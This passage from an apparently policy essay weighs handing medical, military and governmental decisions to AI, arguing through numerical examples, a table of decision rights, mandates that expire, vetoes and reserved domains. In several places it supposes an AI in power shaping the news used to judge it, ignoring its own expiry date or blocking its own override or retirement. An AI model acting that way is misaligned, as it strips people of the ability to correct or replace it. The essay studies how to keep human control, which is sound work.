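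A human veto can add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose an AI would get 200 out of 10,000 diagnoses wrong, and doctors working alone would get 500 wrong. If doctors can overrule the AI, they might correct half its mistakes but also reject 2 per cent of its right answers. That would leave 100 of the AI's mistakes and add 196 new ones, for a total of 296 wrong diagnoses. In this example, the veto improves on the AI alone only if doctors reject fewer than about 1 per cent of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of people working with AI suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

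Supporters also extend the argument to government, which is more ambitious. Health ministry budgets and pandemic responses also affect who lives. If an AI could make those decisions better, supporters can reasonably ask why a death from bad policy should matter less than a death from bad driving.

### The case against

One answer is that nobody could collect the same evidence about an AI that governs as about one that drives. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If an AI were no safer, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could drive that far in about seven months. But a government may decide whether to go to war only a few times in a generation, and nobody sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. An AI in power could also influence the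 news reports and statistics that people would use to judge it.

Another answer is that evidence about performance doesn't settle what to aim for. Nearly everyone in a taxi wants to arrive alive, but voters don't want a national speed limit of 20 miles an hour, even though it would save many lives. They accept some deaths in return for faster journeys, and a record of safe driving doesn't show that an AI would make that trade-off correctly. A superintelligent AI might give excellent advice, perhaps better than any philosopher's, but people who disagree about the goal would still need a way to choose between its recommendation and their own views.

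Opponents also hold that legitimacy and self-determination have value apart from results. Amodei compared AI government to autocracy, which might decide faster than a democracy but would still be wrong. A well-run colony has the same defect, because its inhabitants can't remove their rulers. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) similarly wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this sometimes reduces growth or security.

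This objection has difficulties of its own. Few people would keep human drivers for the sake of self-determination if that meant 32,000 deaths a year, so self-determination must have limited value or matter only for certain decisions. People might also vote for a handover, which would seem to make it legitimate. But a permanent handover would bind children who had no vote and could never reverse it, whereas people who vote for an ordinary government can change their minds at the next election.

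The permanence of a handover also affects whether to delay it. Suppose a good AI government would make each year one unit better than human government would, a bad one would make it one unit worse, and either would last until a thousand years from now. If the chance of choosing a bad one is 5 per cent, a handover now would yield an average gain of 900 units. Ten more years of testing would mean ten fewer years of benefits, but if the tests cut the chance of a bad choice to 4 per cent, the average gain would rise to about 911 units. Even a cut to 4.5 per cent would just about make up for the delay.

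This assumes that people can wait safely. The lab worker in Teslo's essay would probably disagree, because he thinks that nobody can stop superintelligence and that a benevolent ruler is the best protection against extinction. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether companies and governments can slow AI development. Those who think it can't be slowed may accept a handover they dislike. But Alexander's "God" version depends on checking that the AI is benevolent, and being unable to wait doesn't make that easier.

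### Completing a task and governing

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three tasks Amodei gave as examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei called his view of these "mixed". Automation could save many lives, but companies might have to slow or stop some uses so that people can adapt to job losses. Governing is harder to define, since a tax office also completes tasks, so the five decision rights give a more precise test.

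| Decision right | Self-driving taxi | Automated army | AI asked to arrange the world as it sees fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Passengers choose the destination; legislators write the traffic laws | The government | The AI |
| Take the single decision | The AI | The AI | The AI |
| Override or halt | Passengers, the operator and police | Commanders, if they have time | Nobody, unless the AI agrees |
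| Change or retire | The operator and regulators | Whoever controls the software | Nobody, unless the AI agrees |
| Contest or leave | Passengers can complain, sue or take a bus | Civilians can go to court, if the government obeys it | People can appeal only to the AI |

The taxi company has transferred only the single decision, while the last column shows a full handover. The clearest difference between them is the right to change or retire the system, because people who keep that right can use it to recover the others. For example, a city whose traffic system doesn't take complaints into account can replace it with one that does, unless the city has given up that right, in which case it can only request the change.

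By this test, some of Amodei's past remarks are less alarming than they sound. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to people. A scientist who takes orders from an AI has lost some independence, but the university can still shut the project down. An AI that distributed a country's resources by its own standard of merit would be governing, unless people could change the standard.

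Weapons are a harder case. Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. Shooting down a missile looks like a task, and the government still sets the goal. But a government with automated forces would no longer need soldiers' cooperation, even if each weapon did exactly what its commanders wanted. Ball also stresses this danger. Authority would move from many people to a few, though the AI itself might gain none.

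Software is also a difficult case because it can include the next AI. Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that limits on this may be desirable. He didn't say what those limits should be. A model that designs its successor could influence the goals of every later system, including the ones that drive taxis.

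### When many small delegations add up

Delegations that each pass the test alone may fail it together. Suppose a city gives 40 services to AI, from bus timetables to housing applications, and keeps 20 trained people in reserve. Taking back any one service requires five of them. Each department can truthfully tell the council that people could take over its service. But the reserve can cover only four services at once, and all 40 would need 200 people. If the same model runs every service and turns out to have a serious fault, the council can't retire it without shutting down the other 36.

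The council hasn't voted for a handover, and may still debate the budget every spring. Ball warns that people can be heading toward disempowerment while still voting for their representatives. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A council in that position would have the authority to change its systems but wouldn't know which change to make.

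The distinction between tasks and governing is therefore useful for judging a proposal, but not enough for keeping track of a whole government. That requires counting how many decisions people could take back from AI at the same time. A city could test this by running ten randomly chosen services without AI for a week. The test would be expensive and residents would notice, but without it the city might first find out during an emergency whether people can take over.

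### Mandates that expire, vetoes and reserved domains

People could give an AI authority for a fixed period, instead of the usual arrangement in which the system stays until somebody removes it. The authority would lapse unless somebody renewed it, so the system's supporters would have to make their case again. Britain has long applied this principle to its army. The law that allows the armed forces to enforce discipline lapses unless Parliament renews it.

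An expiry date on a mandate works only if someone other than the holder can enforce it. The Roman Republic gave its dictators sweeping powers for at most six months. That limit lasted for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar, both backed by armies, held the office without it. An AI that ran the police could similarly ignore its own expiry date. Dependence could also make the date meaningless, since legislators will renew any mandate if nobody else can do the work. A sensible mandate would therefore require people to run the service for a while before each renewal.

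Elected bodies could also keep a veto. Suppose an AI ministry issues 3,000 orders a year and a parliamentary committee has time to examine 150. If the ministry chooses which ones the committee sees, the veto is of little use. If the committee examines a random 150 and 2 per cent of all orders are bad, it has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad order. Seeing one would probably warn the committee that something is wrong, provided its members can recognise a bad order. But the other 2,850 orders would still take effect unread, so the committee would also need to read all the most serious orders before they took effect.

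Reserved domains go further by keeping some decisions for people even where AI would decide better. Amodei's remark about staying in charge despite worse decisions suggests this approach, as does Ball's principle that human institutions should keep primacy in world affairs. Ball would also require people to be able to trace an AI's high-stakes actions back to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation. This requirement would help people harmed by an AI, but it wouldn't stop the organisation from delegating every decision to AI.

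The harm from keeping decisions under human control depends on which ones people keep. Reserving medicine and driving for humans would lead to many avoidable deaths. People could instead reserve only the decisions that determine whether they can take back the rest, such as who commands the police and army, how elections work, and when to retrain or replace the AI. AI can make cars safer and diagnoses better without controlling these decisions, so much of the argument that it would save lives is compatible with people keeping them.

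The smaller list would have drawbacks too. If an elected government chose to fight a war that an AI would have avoided, people would die because voters had kept that decision. A country that waits for human approval may also act more slowly than an enemy that doesn't, which is the kind of instability that worries Mowshowitz. An agreement between the two countries to keep people in command could remove that disadvantage, but only if each could verify that the other was complying.
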